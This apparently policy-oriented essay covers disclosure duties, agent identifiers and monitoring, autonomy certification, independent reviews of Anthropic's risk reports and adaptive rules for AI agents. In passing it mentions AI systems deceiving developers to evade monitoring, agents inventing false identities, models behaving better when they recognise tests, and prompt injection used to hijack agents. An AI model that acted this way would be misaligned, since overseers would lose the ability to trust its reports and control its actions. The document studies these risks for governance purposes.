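A vote on whether insurers may let AI agents refuse claims means little if only the insurers know whether agents already refuse them. Companies know how much their agents do on their own, but they have little reason to volunteer unflattering details. Laws in the EU and California now require some disclosure, and researchers have proposed several ways to go further.

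### Four audiences and what the law gives them

An agent's users need to know what it may do alone, when it will ask first and how to stop it. A landlord who gets an email from a housing office's agent needs to know that software wrote it and who is responsible for it. Regulators need test results, incident reports and logs, but sharing these more widely would overwhelm most other readers and expose tenants' payslips. The public needs summaries simple enough to compare.

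| Audience | Legal duty that comes closest | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | EU AI Act, Article 13: instructions that cover a high-risk system's limits and human oversight | Postponed from August 2026 to December 2027 for most such systems |
| People dealing with an agent | EU AI Act, Article 50: notice that they are dealing with AI | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| Regulators | California's SB 53: reports of critical safety incidents | In force since 1 January 2026 |
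| The public | California's SB 53: published safety frameworks and summaries of risk assessments | In force since 1 January 2026 |

Article 13 would eventually help the housing office if it were in the EU, because the AI Act treats systems that assess eligibility for public benefits as high-risk. But the instructions required by Article 13 go to organisations, so somebody with a personal shopping agent has to rely on ordinary consumer law. In the EU, that law requires sellers to describe a digital service's main features before the sale. A seller might meet this requirement by saying that the agent "can make purchases", even though the buyer mostly wants to know whether it will ask before buying.

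Under Article 50, people who interact directly with an AI system must be told that it is AI no later than the first contact, unless this is obvious. The notice doesn't have to state whose system it is, so the landlord may still not know where to complain. An agent that fills in a restaurant's online booking form arguably doesn't interact directly with anybody, although the restaurant loses money if the agent cancels an hour before dinner.

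SB 53 covers developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. One reportable incident directly related to autonomy is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An agent that wrongly refused rent support to 5,000 tenants would probably not meet this high threshold. Under a broader EU duty, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office since August 2025.

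Regulators also need to know how often an agent acts, or they will misread the incident reports. If one agent causes 12 incidents in a million payments and another causes three in 10,000, the second has fewer incidents but a rate 25 times as high.

SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and of outside evaluators' role in it. They can redact trade secrets and security details if they describe and justify the redactions. But the law regulates whoever trains the model, so the public learns little about a firm that builds an agent on top of one. None of these duties requires a company to publish the level of autonomy at which its agent runs.

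### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

Most of these duties also rely on companies to describe their own systems accurately. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, assess three measures that would produce evidence while agents are running: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. They concentrate on agents already in use because tests before release cannot show which tools users will connect to an agent or what they will ask it to do. They also want visibility into agents that organisations such as banks build for their own use.

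An agent identifier shows whether an AI agent is involved in an interaction, and which one. It resembles the watermark on an AI-generated image but covers everything the agent does, including bookings and payments. If a housing office's email carried an identifier, a landlord could check that the office's agent sent it before replying with a copy of the tenancy agreement.

Real-time monitoring means checking an agent's activity as it happens. The deployer is well placed to do this because it runs the agent on its own systems and can see the inputs and outputs. If an agent sends the same request for bank details to 400 landlords in a minute, each landlord sees only one request and may not find it suspicious, but the deployer can see all of them and stop the agent.

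Activity logs help a supervisor trace individual mistakes, but Chan and colleagues also want them for harms that appear slowly or are spread thinly. Their example is an agent that finds, interviews and hires staff for a company over several years. A bias in its choices might become obvious only when decisions are compared across many companies. The housing office could have a similar problem if its agent asked 6% of all tenants for a second payslip but 15% of self-employed tenants. Each request might look reasonable, and only the pooled logs would show the difference.

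Agents that create other agents make all three measures harder to apply. Stopping a harmful agent also means stopping any sub-agents it has started, and Chan and colleagues warn that methods for detecting sub-agents are lacking. An identifier that doesn't pass from an agent to its sub-agents would therefore be easy to lose.

Some people also run agents on their own computers or rented ones, where no deployer can see the activity. Chan and colleagues suggest that the companies that rent out computing power could help oversee large operations of this kind, but these companies might learn a great deal about their customers. Centralised monitoring has a similar drawback, because a deployer that can watch millions of agents gains power over the people who use them. For these reasons, the paper does not recommend immediate adoption.

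### Linking an agent to someone who answers for it

An identifier alone doesn't help a landlord who wants compensation, because the landlord needs a person or company to sue. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, as part of a wider proposal for shared systems outside the agents. They compare training a model to behave well with training drivers, and this infrastructure with traffic lights and speed cameras. Both are useful, and the infrastructure still works when the training has failed.

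Three parts of the infrastructure concern disclosure. Identity binding checks the identity of a person or company and links it to an agent. Certification is a way to make and verify claims about the agent, such as which data it collects, which tools it can reach and how much autonomy it is allowed. Somebody can revoke these claims later. An agent ID combines this information.

The ID belongs to an instance, meaning one running copy of the agent with its own user, tools and memory. Two copies of the same model can pose very different risks. The housing office might run one copy that only reads payslips and another that sends money, and a certificate for the first would not show that the second is safe.

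Identity binding does not require the owner's name to be public. A car's number plate lets the police find the driver without revealing the driver's name to passers-by. Similarly, a trusted intermediary could hold the identity of an agent's user and release it only for legal action. The other party would learn only that a real person or company is responsible. This would protect, for example, somebody whose agent is asking clinics about an embarrassing illness. However, the intermediary would hold a valuable list of who is doing what, which it would have to protect from theft and government snooping.

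Fraudsters can evade disclosure rules by stripping identifying data from a message, and researchers have shown that watermarks may be removable too. An agent that invents false identities, as agents did in the UK AI Security Institute's test, will not label itself honestly. Identifiers mostly work by letting honest agents prove who they are, so that a bank or booking site can refuse the rest. Chan and colleagues compare this to web browsers warning people about sites without a secure connection. They also suggest separate channels for agents' traffic, which would let a site limit what agents can do without inconveniencing human visitors.

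IDs for AI agents depend on wide adoption, because an ID is useless if the software receiving it, such as a landlord's email program, doesn't recognise it. But a tool for undoing an agent's actions helps even the first organisation that installs it, so an organisation with little money should probably start with that tool. A government that wants agents to have IDs may have to require them or fund a common standard.

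### How much companies disclose voluntarily

Few companies disclose much about the safety of their AI agents. Among the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer and colleagues found published results from internal safety tests for only five (17%) and information about outside testing for only seven (23%). By the researchers' own ratings, 13 agents were at the frontier of autonomy, and only four of those had published safety tests of the agent itself.

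Some companies may have disclosed more since the index's cut-off at the end of 2025. Some may also have tested their agents thoroughly without publishing the results, but that possibility should reassure people only a little, since companies usually have a reason to advertise good results.

Finding out how autonomous an AI agent is requires testing the finished product, not just the underlying model. For example, a developer may report that its model refuses to help with fraud, but this does not show what happens after a deployer connects the model to a payment system and lets it run overnight.

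### Autonomy certificates

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes such a test for its autonomy certificates, which would cap an agent's level of autonomy. Each certificate would apply to one combination of model, instructions and tools in one environment, and other agents and developers could read it before dealing with the agent.

The developer first gives an outside body a working copy of the agent, deployed privately for testing, and an "autonomy case", which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. For the housing office's agent, a case for level 4 might include the code that blocks payments without consent and records of 1,000 trial applications. The autonomy case is modelled on the safety case, in which a developer argues that a system is safe for a stated use. But an autonomy case supports only a conclusion about the agent's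 level, not its safety, because an agent can be dangerous at any level.

The outside body then runs its own private tests. The body could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a for-profit company, or a non-profit such as METR, which evaluates advanced AI models. If the tests support the case, the body issues the certificate. If they don't, it tells the developer, who can submit a revised agent, a revised case or both.

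Keeping the tests private stops the developer from preparing the agent for the exact questions, but the agent may still recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that Anthropic's models do this more often than the company believes.

A change to the agent or its environment can invalidate the certificate. The developer then has to apply again, though minor updates get a shorter review. Suppose the housing office gives its certified agent a tool that edits the tenant database. The agent can now take actions that nobody tested, and some of them may need consent. If customers can add tools themselves, as they can with many business agents, the developer may not know that the certificate has lapsed. The certifier could approve a fixed list of tools, and the software could suspend the certificate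 when somebody adds another.

Certificates could also help people combine agents. If every agent in a team runs at level 1, they will all wait for somebody to give them work. If every agent runs at level 5, they may communicate so little that people struggle to steer or audit the team.

A for-profit certifier that developers pay has a reason to be lenient, because a developer it rejects can go to another certifier. A public register of failed applications would make this harder, though it might discourage developers from applying for a voluntary certificate.

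### Testing how much help an agent needs

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* suggests an "assisted evaluation" to help certifiers find an agent's autonomy level. The tester chooses a pass mark, then runs the agent on a set of tasks without help. If the agent fails, the tester repeats the tasks with more and more human involvement until it passes. The kind of help it needed to pass determines its level.

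Suppose a certifier tests the housing office's agent on 200 invented applications and sets the pass mark at 95%.

| Round | Help from the tester | Correct applications | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (level 5) | 164 | 82% |
| 2 | Approves or rejects actions (level 4) | 178 | 89% |
| 3 | Also answers questions and gives feedback (level 3) | 192 | 96% |

The agent passes in round 3, so it gets level 3. The certifier could have saved some work by guessing that level and starting there. After the agent passed, one more round at level 4 would have confirmed that it couldn't manage with less help. A level 1 agent would need all five rounds if the certifier started from the highest level.

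The result depends heavily on the pass mark. The same agent would be level 4 at 85% and level 5 at 80%. Chance also affects the result, because with 200 applications the 96% has a margin of error of almost three percentage points either way. A certifier should therefore fix the pass mark before testing and publish it with the level.

A more serious flaw is that the evaluation measures how much help the agent *needs* to succeed, not whether it will *ask* for help. The housing office could remove every approval point from the agent in this example and let it run overnight. The agent would still need level 3 help to reach 95%, but it would be running at level 5 and getting 18% of applications wrong. Conversely, a better model might pass in round 1 and earn a level 5 rating even if its developer has programmed it to request consent for every payment. The rating would then track capability, which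 the five levels were supposed to keep separate from autonomy.

The certifier therefore also has to test whether the agent stops when it should. It could plant 50 applications with a contradiction that only a tenant can resolve, such as two payslips for the same month with different amounts. Suppose the agent asks about 30 of them and guesses on the other 20, getting half of those right. An accuracy score would count only the 10 wrong guesses, but the certifier should count all 20 because the agent should have asked each time.

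The essay also mentions code inspection as a cheaper first check than repeated trials. An inspector reads the software that runs the agent to see, for example, whether it can reach the payment tool without a person's consent. Inspection carries no risk that the agent will do damage during the test, but it reveals little about how the agent and user behave together, such as whether the agent asks clear questions. For a limit that the code enforces, though, inspection may be better evidence than a trial. If the software always blocks payments until somebody consents, the limit holds even when the model fails to ask.

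An assisted evaluation is still useful to a deployer. The housing office would learn that its agent makes far fewer mistakes when somebody answers its questions, and could staff the service accordingly. But the office shouldn't present that result as proof of how the agent behaves without help.

### What disclosure achieves and what it costs

The main benefit of disclosure is that people can adjust how much they trust a system. A housing office could tell a tenant, "An agent calculated this payment from a monthly income of $1,840. Reply if that is wrong." A tenant who earns $1,480 would notice that the agent had misread the payslip. A general notice such as "We use AI to improve our services" would satisfy many people's idea of transparency, but it wouldn't help the tenant find the error.

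Disclosure also makes false claims riskier. If a company states publicly that its agent never deletes a file without asking, a customer can disprove the claim with a single log. A vague promise of "appropriate human oversight" is much harder to disprove, so a disclosure rule should require specific statements about named actions.

However, specific statements can help attackers. If the housing office announces that it checks only payments above $1,000, a fraudster will claim $990. The office could instead publish that it checks large and unusual payments, and give the exact threshold only to the regulator. Logs and incident reports are useful because they contain details of what people did, but those details also raise privacy problems. A regulator can often work with a sample that has names removed, though people in a small town may still be identifiable.

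Compliance costs fall hardest on small firms. If a yearly audit and report cost $50,000, a firm with $1 billion in revenue would spend 0.005% of it on them, and a firm with $500,000 would spend 10%. California responds by placing its heaviest duties on large developers. That is reasonable for catastrophic risks, which probably depend on the most powerful models. It works less well for agents in general, because a small firm can build a harmful agent on a large developer's model. A one-page standard form listing the agent's tools, approval points and responsible owner would be cheap enough to require from everyone.

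A tenant also needs some way to act on the information. If the only office that provides rent support uses an agent, the tenant can't apply elsewhere. A notice then helps only if the tenant also has a right to correct the facts or appeal to a person. Otherwise the notice may mainly protect the office, which can say it told everyone.

### Public evidence and confidential access

Companies usually choose what to publish, and an accurate report can still leave out the evidence that would worry its readers. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) give a clear example in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their review for METR covered Anthropic's claim that its models, as of July 2026, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. They used the internal version of the company's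 August report.

The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their best guess was still that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

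The reason the risk is low matters as much as the conclusion that it is low. If good monitoring keeps it low, it may stay low when Anthropic releases a stronger model, but if limited capability keeps it low, a stronger model removes that protection. Someone who read only the public version could therefore have agreed with the reviewers about July and been much too confident about the following year.

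This is good evidence for confidential access, but the access had limits. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the report, so they could not look for problems that Anthropic had also left out of the internal version. Anthropic could also redact the review or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Still, a veto limits what outsiders can infer from such reviews in general. If METR wrote ten reviews of a company, four of them critical, and the company blocked three of those four, the public would see one critical review in seven and think the company's record was much better than it was.

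In a similar exercise in March, Anthropic shared an unredacted report and other materials about its Claude Opus 4.6 model with METR for the earlier *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). METR found that the report generally represented its evidence clearly, and its review covered the redactions in the public version. Outsiders could then learn from somebody other than Anthropic what kind of evidence they were missing.

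In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team now has much deeper access, similar to an employee's, and will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic wants evaluators to have no equity in the company and hopes they will come to understand its systems about as well as it does. Anthropic says it does not publish everything because some of the information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive.

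Deeper access did not give the public more evidence, at least at first. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers.

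That may be a good reason, because publishing a faster way to build powerful models could make everybody less safe. But a company would also want to withhold such a method for purely commercial reasons, and readers cannot tell which motive decided a particular cut. One valuable protection was METR's right to disclose that Anthropic had used its redaction powers and whether the findings depended on the missing material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

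*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's article, compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and considered this more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement fits the central estimate but omits the uncertainty, which somebody worried about exceeding a factor of two would most want to know.

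In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) objects to relying on confidential judgement at all. An accountant can audit a company privately because accounting has settled standards, and other accountants know roughly what an audit involves. Research on whether AI systems might escape human control has no settled methods yet, and companies don't make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or reject. Cotra argues that people cannot develop such standards if they see only experts' opinions and not the evidence.

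Much of the redacted evidence in METR's October assessment had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about it. A second team of experts is very useful when experts disagree about what the evidence means, but redaction prevents that team from checking the first team's work.

Evaluators need confidential access to the raw evidence to check whether a company's summary is fair, and other researchers need as much of that evidence as possible to be public so they can check the evaluators' methods. A regulator could combine confidential access with public disclosure by letting several evaluators see everything, removing the company's veto, and deciding for itself which redactions are justified. Some commercial secrets lose their value quickly, so the company could publish them after a year or two, but information that would help somebody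 build a weapon should stay secret for longer.

Even a well-informed evaluator may have no power to act. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published that conclusion in November, almost four months after the date it concerned. As a non-profit, METR could not require Anthropic to change anything.

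## Rules that change autonomy as evidence comes in

METR thought that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold, but the finding had no automatic consequences. An adaptive rule sets in advance what happens after such a finding.

### The parts of an adaptive rule

Suppose an officer at the housing office approves every payment the agent proposes, and the office wants to drop that step if the agent turns out to be reliable. Its rule might look like this:

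| Part | The housing office's rule |
|---|---|
| Starting level | An officer approves every payment |
| Measure | Serious errors, meaning payments wrong by more than half the tenant's rent |
| Threshold for more autonomy | No serious error in 3,000 consecutive payments |
| Threshold for less autonomy | Two serious errors within any 1,000 payments |
| Who decides | An auditor from outside the housing office |
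| Speed of withdrawal | Any officer can restore approval within a minute |
| Review date | The permission lapses after 12 months unless the auditor renews it |

The measure has to count errors in what the agent proposed. If the office counted only errors in what it paid, it would miss the mistakes that officers corrected, and the agent would look more accurate than it is.

The office would save $40,000 a year by ending its reviews, which is a good reason for someone else to judge the evidence. The thresholds are value judgements, so they also suit the kind of public review described earlier.

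The agent needs months to gain more autonomy, but an officer can remove it in a minute, because leaving a faulty agent running is a much more serious mistake than restricting a sound one. If an officer restores the approval requirement without good reason, the office pays $4 per payment until the auditor lifts the requirement again, whereas tenants may lose their homes if a faulty agent keeps running.

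### How many clean cases are enough

The figure of 3,000 comes from the rule of thumb that earlier sections applied to rare disasters. If an agent makes a serious error in a share p of cases, and the cases are independent, the chance that n cases in a row are all clean is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent makes serious errors in a small fraction p of cases, its chance of handling n cases without one falls to 5% when n is about 3 ÷ p. An agent that makes a serious error in one case in 1,000 would therefore get through 3,000 cases without one only about 5% of the time. If an agent does get through 3,000 cases without a serious error, the office can say with 95% confidence that its true rate is below one in 1,000.

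A rule that allows no errors will also fail many good agents. An agent with a true serious-error rate of one in 10,000, a tenth of the office's limit, still has a 26% chance of making at least one serious error in 3,000 cases. The office can reduce this problem by allowing an error or two and asking for more cases.

| Serious errors allowed | Cases needed to support a rate below 1 in 1,000 | Chance that an agent with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 passes |
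|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 74% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 92% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 97% |

The office has to choose a row before it starts. If it aims for 3,000 clean cases, finds one error and then switches to the second row, an agent with a true error rate of one in 1,000 passes almost 8% of the time instead of 5%. If a developer submits ten slightly different versions that all have that error rate, the chance that at least one passes rises to 40%.

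The calculation also assumes that officers notice every error. If they catch only 60% of errors, 3,000 payments with no detected errors support an error rate below about one in 600, and the office needs 5,000 such payments to support a rate below one in 1,000.

Independence between cases matters just as much. Suppose the 3,000 payments came from 100 employers, and all the payslips from each employer looked alike. An agent that can read one payslip from an employer can probably read the other 29, so the 3,000 payments may provide little more evidence than 100 independent cases. That would support only the claim that the error rate is below about 3%.

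### Why a change can restart the count

A new model may fail in cases that the old one handled well, so the old model's clean record is weak evidence about the new one. IMDA recommends that organisations define in advance which changes trigger a new review. Its examples include updates to the model, modified tools, a different business context and a decline in performance. A small change to the agent's instructions might get a light review, while a new model or a change in autonomy might need a full one.

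At 10,000 payments a year, the housing office needs about 16 weeks to collect 3,000 cases. If the developer replaces the model every 12 weeks and each replacement restarts the count, the agent can never qualify, however good it is. The office could keep using the old version for as long as the developer supports it. It could also run the new version on 3,000 closed applications whose correct payments it already knows. Testing on closed applications is a good way to check the agent's calculations but a poor way to check its conversations, because an old file can't show how a tenant would have answered the new agent's questions.

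Conditions can change even if the model stays the same. A record from a year when most tenants had steady jobs may not carry over to a recession, when many have irregular incomes. Ending approval by an officer also changes conditions, because fraudsters who stayed away while every payment was checked may try again once they learn that nobody checks. The first months without approval therefore need closer auditing than the record alone would justify.

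### Staged rollouts, trials, expiry dates and if-then commitments

The simplest adaptive rule is a staged rollout. IMDA suggests staging by who uses the agent, which tools it has, or which systems it can reach. Singapore's GovTech, which builds the government's digital services, introduced two coding agents in October 2025 and a third in April 2026. At first, only its own staff could use them, only on lower-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. In the second phase, it is extending access to other agencies and later to contractors, with a list of approved tools. It also lets users put the agents in sandboxes, confined spaces where the agents can run some commands without asking permission.

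GovTech's case study describes what the agency learned from the first phase but gives no error rate or threshold that would have stopped the second phase. In another of IMDA's case studies, employees at Stability Solutions, a data company, vet outsiders' messages before a public-facing agent sees them. The company expects the vetting to become unnecessary as the agent improves, but the case study doesn't specify how much improvement would be enough. Both are sensible ways to start, but an organisation that sets no threshold in advance can always decide afterwards that the evidence was good enough.

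A regulatory sandbox is a trial that a regulator supervises, unlike the sandboxes that isolate software. Google and three Singaporean government agencies ran a sandbox for computer-use agents, and one task was to help people apply for social assistance. In a significant number of cases, the agent included personal details that the application didn't require. Its written reasoning showed that it sometimes treated the details as relevant, or assumed that it had to pass on everything it had. A sandbox can reveal this problem before an agent sends thousands of tenants' medical histories to a housing office. But a trial with expert supervisors may make an agent look safer than it will be in an office where nobody reads its reasoning.

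European governments are due to have at least one AI sandbox running in each country by 2 August 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

Expiry dates force someone to review a rule, but their effect depends on whether the permission or the restriction expires. If the agent's permission to make payments without approval lapses after a year, the office has to make the case for renewing it. If an approval requirement lapses instead, whoever wants to keep it has to make the case, and tenants are unlikely to have a lobbyist to do that for them. For risky actions, the expiry date should therefore apply to the permission.

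In an if-then commitment, a developer promises that if its models reach a certain capability, it will put certain safeguards in place or stop. People who disagree about when a dangerous capability will arrive can still agree on what to do when it does. The drawback is that the developer usually tests its own models and interprets its own promise.

Rapid AI progress makes this worse. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* argues that it could make extreme risks much harder to manage, and that developers who feel they must "rush or fall behind" become less cautious. Suppose a safeguard takes six months to build and the warning sign appears three months before the safeguard is needed. To keep its promise, a company would have to stop for three months while competitors carry on, and that is when it would be most tempted to reinterpret the promise.

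### California's permits for driverless cars

California has granted autonomy to driverless cars in stages and has also taken it back. Since 2018, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has had separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and offering the service to the public. A second agency, the California Public Utilities Commission, decides whether a company can charge passengers. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, went through all the stages.

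| Date | What happened to Cruise |
|---|---|
| October 2020 | The DMV allowed testing without a safety driver |
| September 2021 | The DMV allowed a public service at night in parts of San Francisco, at up to 30 miles per hour |
| June 2022 | The Commission allowed fares for driverless rides at night |
| 10 August 2023 | The Commission allowed paid rides across the city at any hour |
| 18 August 2023 | The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet after crashes, including one with a fire engine |
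| 24 October 2023 | The DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits |

The suspension followed an accident on 2 October. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. The DMV said that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV also said that Cruise did not initially show it the footage of the dragging, but Cruise disputed this.

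The DMV returned Cruise to an earlier stage, testing with a safety driver, instead of banning it. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide within days, and General Motors ended its funding for the robotaxi business in December 2024. Waymo, Cruise's main competitor, kept its permits and continued to expand.

US roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles driven, so by the 3 ÷ n rule a company would need to drive well over 200 million miles without a death to show that its cars are safer than human drivers. California issued the permits on much less evidence and relied on its power to withdraw permission. That is reasonable if withdrawal is quick, but this one took 22 days, and the DMV depended partly on footage that the company held. In 22 days, an AI agent that makes 10,000 payments a day would make 220,000.

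The case also shows the limits of staging when regulators disagree. The Commission expanded the service eight days before the DMV asked the company for cuts. A rule should name one body that can tighten restrictions even if the others disagree.

### Pre-approved changes to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has dealt with a different part of the problem, which is how to update a product without restarting its approval. In February 2020, it authorised Caption Guidance, software that helps users take ultrasound images of the heart, together with a plan for future changes. Congress gave such plans a legal basis in December 2022, and the FDA published final guidance on them for AI devices in December 2024.

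The manufacturer writes a plan that describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can release an update that follows it without a new application. For example, a company might plan to retrain its software on images from more types of scanner, and to release the new version only if it still detects at least 90% of cases in a fixed set of scans.

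The regulator approves the test once, so it doesn't have to approve each version that passes. The housing office's auditor could do the same by approving a set of 3,000 closed applications that every new model must process without a serious error before it handles payments. The auditor would have to refresh the set and keep it secret, or developers could tune their models to it.

These plans are mostly for maintaining how well a device does its existing job. The FDA expects changes to stay within the device's intended use, and a change from advising a doctor to diagnosing alone would usually need a new application. The plans are therefore much more useful for updating a model than for raising its autonomy. So far, they have let manufacturers make planned updates faster, but that doesn't show that patients do better.

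### Where the comparison with agents fails

A driverless car does one task, so a regulator can count miles and crashes. A general-purpose agent may book hotels and also edit a customer database. Ten thousand perfect hotel bookings are almost no evidence about whether it will delete the database, and no single unit, like miles for cars, measures its experience with both tasks.

Car crashes are also easy to notice, but an agent's errors may not be. A tenant whom an agent wrongly refuses may assume the refusal was correct, and the error then never enters the record that the rule relies on. Agents also face deliberate attacks. Other drivers seldom try to make a car crash, but people hide instructions in documents to hijack agents, and they change their methods when the old ones stop working. A clean record against past attacks may therefore be a poor guide to how an agent will handle new ones.

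The FDA's approach assumes that the manufacturer controls the updates and that the device has a stated purpose. A firm that builds an agent on someone else's model may not control when that model is updated or what changes, and its customers can add tools the firm never tested.

The comparison works much better for an agent with a narrow job. If the housing office's agent can only read applications and propose rent payments, the office can count cases, define a serious error and test each new model on the same set of cases. Deployers who want to justify giving their agents more autonomy therefore have a reason to restrict the agents' tasks first.

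### Two revisions in 2026

Singapore revised its framework for AI agents within four months of launching it. The country's digital ministry introduced the framework on 22 January as a "living document" and invited comments (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May, with changes based on feedback from more than 60 companies.

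Several changes made the advice stricter or more specific. IMDA extended its list of risk factors, added risks from groups of agents, and recommended that organisations monitor how often and how quickly reviewers overrule an agent. It also added the advice on reviewing changes to models and tools. This is some evidence against the view that companies use consultation only to weaken rules.

But the framework is voluntary, so companies had less reason to fight the additions than they would if breaking them could lead to a fine. Frequent revision also creates work. Baker McKenzie advised organisations to check their internal controls against the new version, and a small firm may not be able to afford to do that every four months.

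By contrast, the European Union postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for most such systems, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover.

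The delay happened because the technical standards that companies could follow to show compliance were not ready. European Parliament Research records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still working on the others. Without standards, a company could spend heavily on a form of human oversight that a regulator later rejected.

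Lawmakers postponed the duties in response to evidence, but the Act had not said in advance that late standards would delay them. A company that spent $200,000 to be ready by August 2026 gained little over one that did nothing, and next time both may wait. The European Commission had proposed a more adaptive rule, under which the duties would start a set number of months after it confirmed that the standards were ready, and no later than the present dates. The final law kept only the dates, which are easier to plan around, but if the standards are late again, lawmakers will face the same choice in 2027.

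In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) criticises the delay for a different reason. Raposo thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, and that the amendments are mostly cosmetic and only bought time. Moving the date doesn't settle whether the requirements are too demanding, and the delay is useful only if somebody uses the extra months to find out which duties work.

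### Continuous tracking or fixed tiers

A rule can also become outdated when people change how they use a system, even if the software stays the same. Engin and Hand (2025), in *Toward Adaptive Categories*, argue that fixed risk tiers and levels of autonomy miss such changes. They want organisations to continuously track who really makes the decisions (authority), how far the system runs without people (autonomy), and who is responsible for the results (accountability).

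Engin and Hand give the example of software that advises doctors. At first the doctors check its recommendations and often disagree. As they come to trust it, they rarely overrule it, and its recommendations in practice become the decisions. It is still labeled "advisory", and the hospital's safeguards are still those for a system that only advises. Engin and Hand suggest regular audits of how often doctors overrule the software, so that the hospital notices the shift before it causes harm.

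They also identify points at which the type of oversight should change. When people can no longer check every output, for instance, an organisation should move to statistical audits and better handling of unusual cases. When a system goes from giving information to making decisions, people need stronger ways to overrule it and a formal statement of who is accountable. The housing office would reach the first point when its officers stopped approving every payment.

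Tiers for AI could work like credit scoring, as adjustable cut-offs on underlying measurements. A bank scores every borrower on a continuous scale but still needs a cut-off for lending, and it can move the cut-off when the economy changes without redesigning the scale.

The strongest argument against adaptive rules is that fixed tiers are easier to enforce. A regulator can check whether a system assesses benefit claims, and a company knows before it starts building which duties will apply. Proving in court that a system's authority has risen from moderate to high is much harder, because a company that disliked the result could dispute the measure, the sample and the date.

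Continuous measures are also noisy. Suppose a hospital's doctors overrule the software in 5% of cases, and a rule requires extra safeguards when an audit finds a rate below 4%. If the hospital audits 100 cases a month, it will find a rate below 4% about three times a year by chance. Auditing 1,000 cases a month would cut this to less than once a year, at ten times the cost. The hospital could also wait for two low results in a row, which would make false alarms rarer but delay the response to a real change. Even a real fall may only mean that the software has improved.

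Engin and Hand accept much of this. They warn that rules which change too quickly cause uncertainty and overreact to noise, and they concede that there are no standard ways to measure their three dimensions. They propose keeping tiers such as the EU's as a baseline and using tracking to adjust oversight within them. This division seems right, because a tier can set the minimum that a court will enforce, while a hospital can use tracking to see when that minimum is no longer enough. Tracking should be able to trigger added safeguards quickly, but removing the minimum should require a formal decision.

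### Late 2026 proposals to pace AI development

Two leading AI companies proposed adaptive limits on AI development itself in November 2026. Anthropic's chief executive had argued in September that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he then outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that builds better AI, and broader pacing of the most advanced models (Amodei, 2026).

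Under the speed limit, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter wait of 14 days, and has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*).

The length of the wait matters most if development becomes very fast. If each model must wait before helping to build the next, a 90-day wait allows at most about four generations a year, even if building a model takes no time. A 60-day wait allows six, and a 14-day wait allows 26. Anthropic's version gives evaluators some time with each model but would hardly slow a rapid cycle.

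The rule also needs a definition of "much stronger". If the wait applies only to improvements of at least 50% on some agreed scale, a company could double its model's score through four improvements of 20% each without ever waiting. Lawmakers could prevent this by measuring the improvement since the last completed wait.

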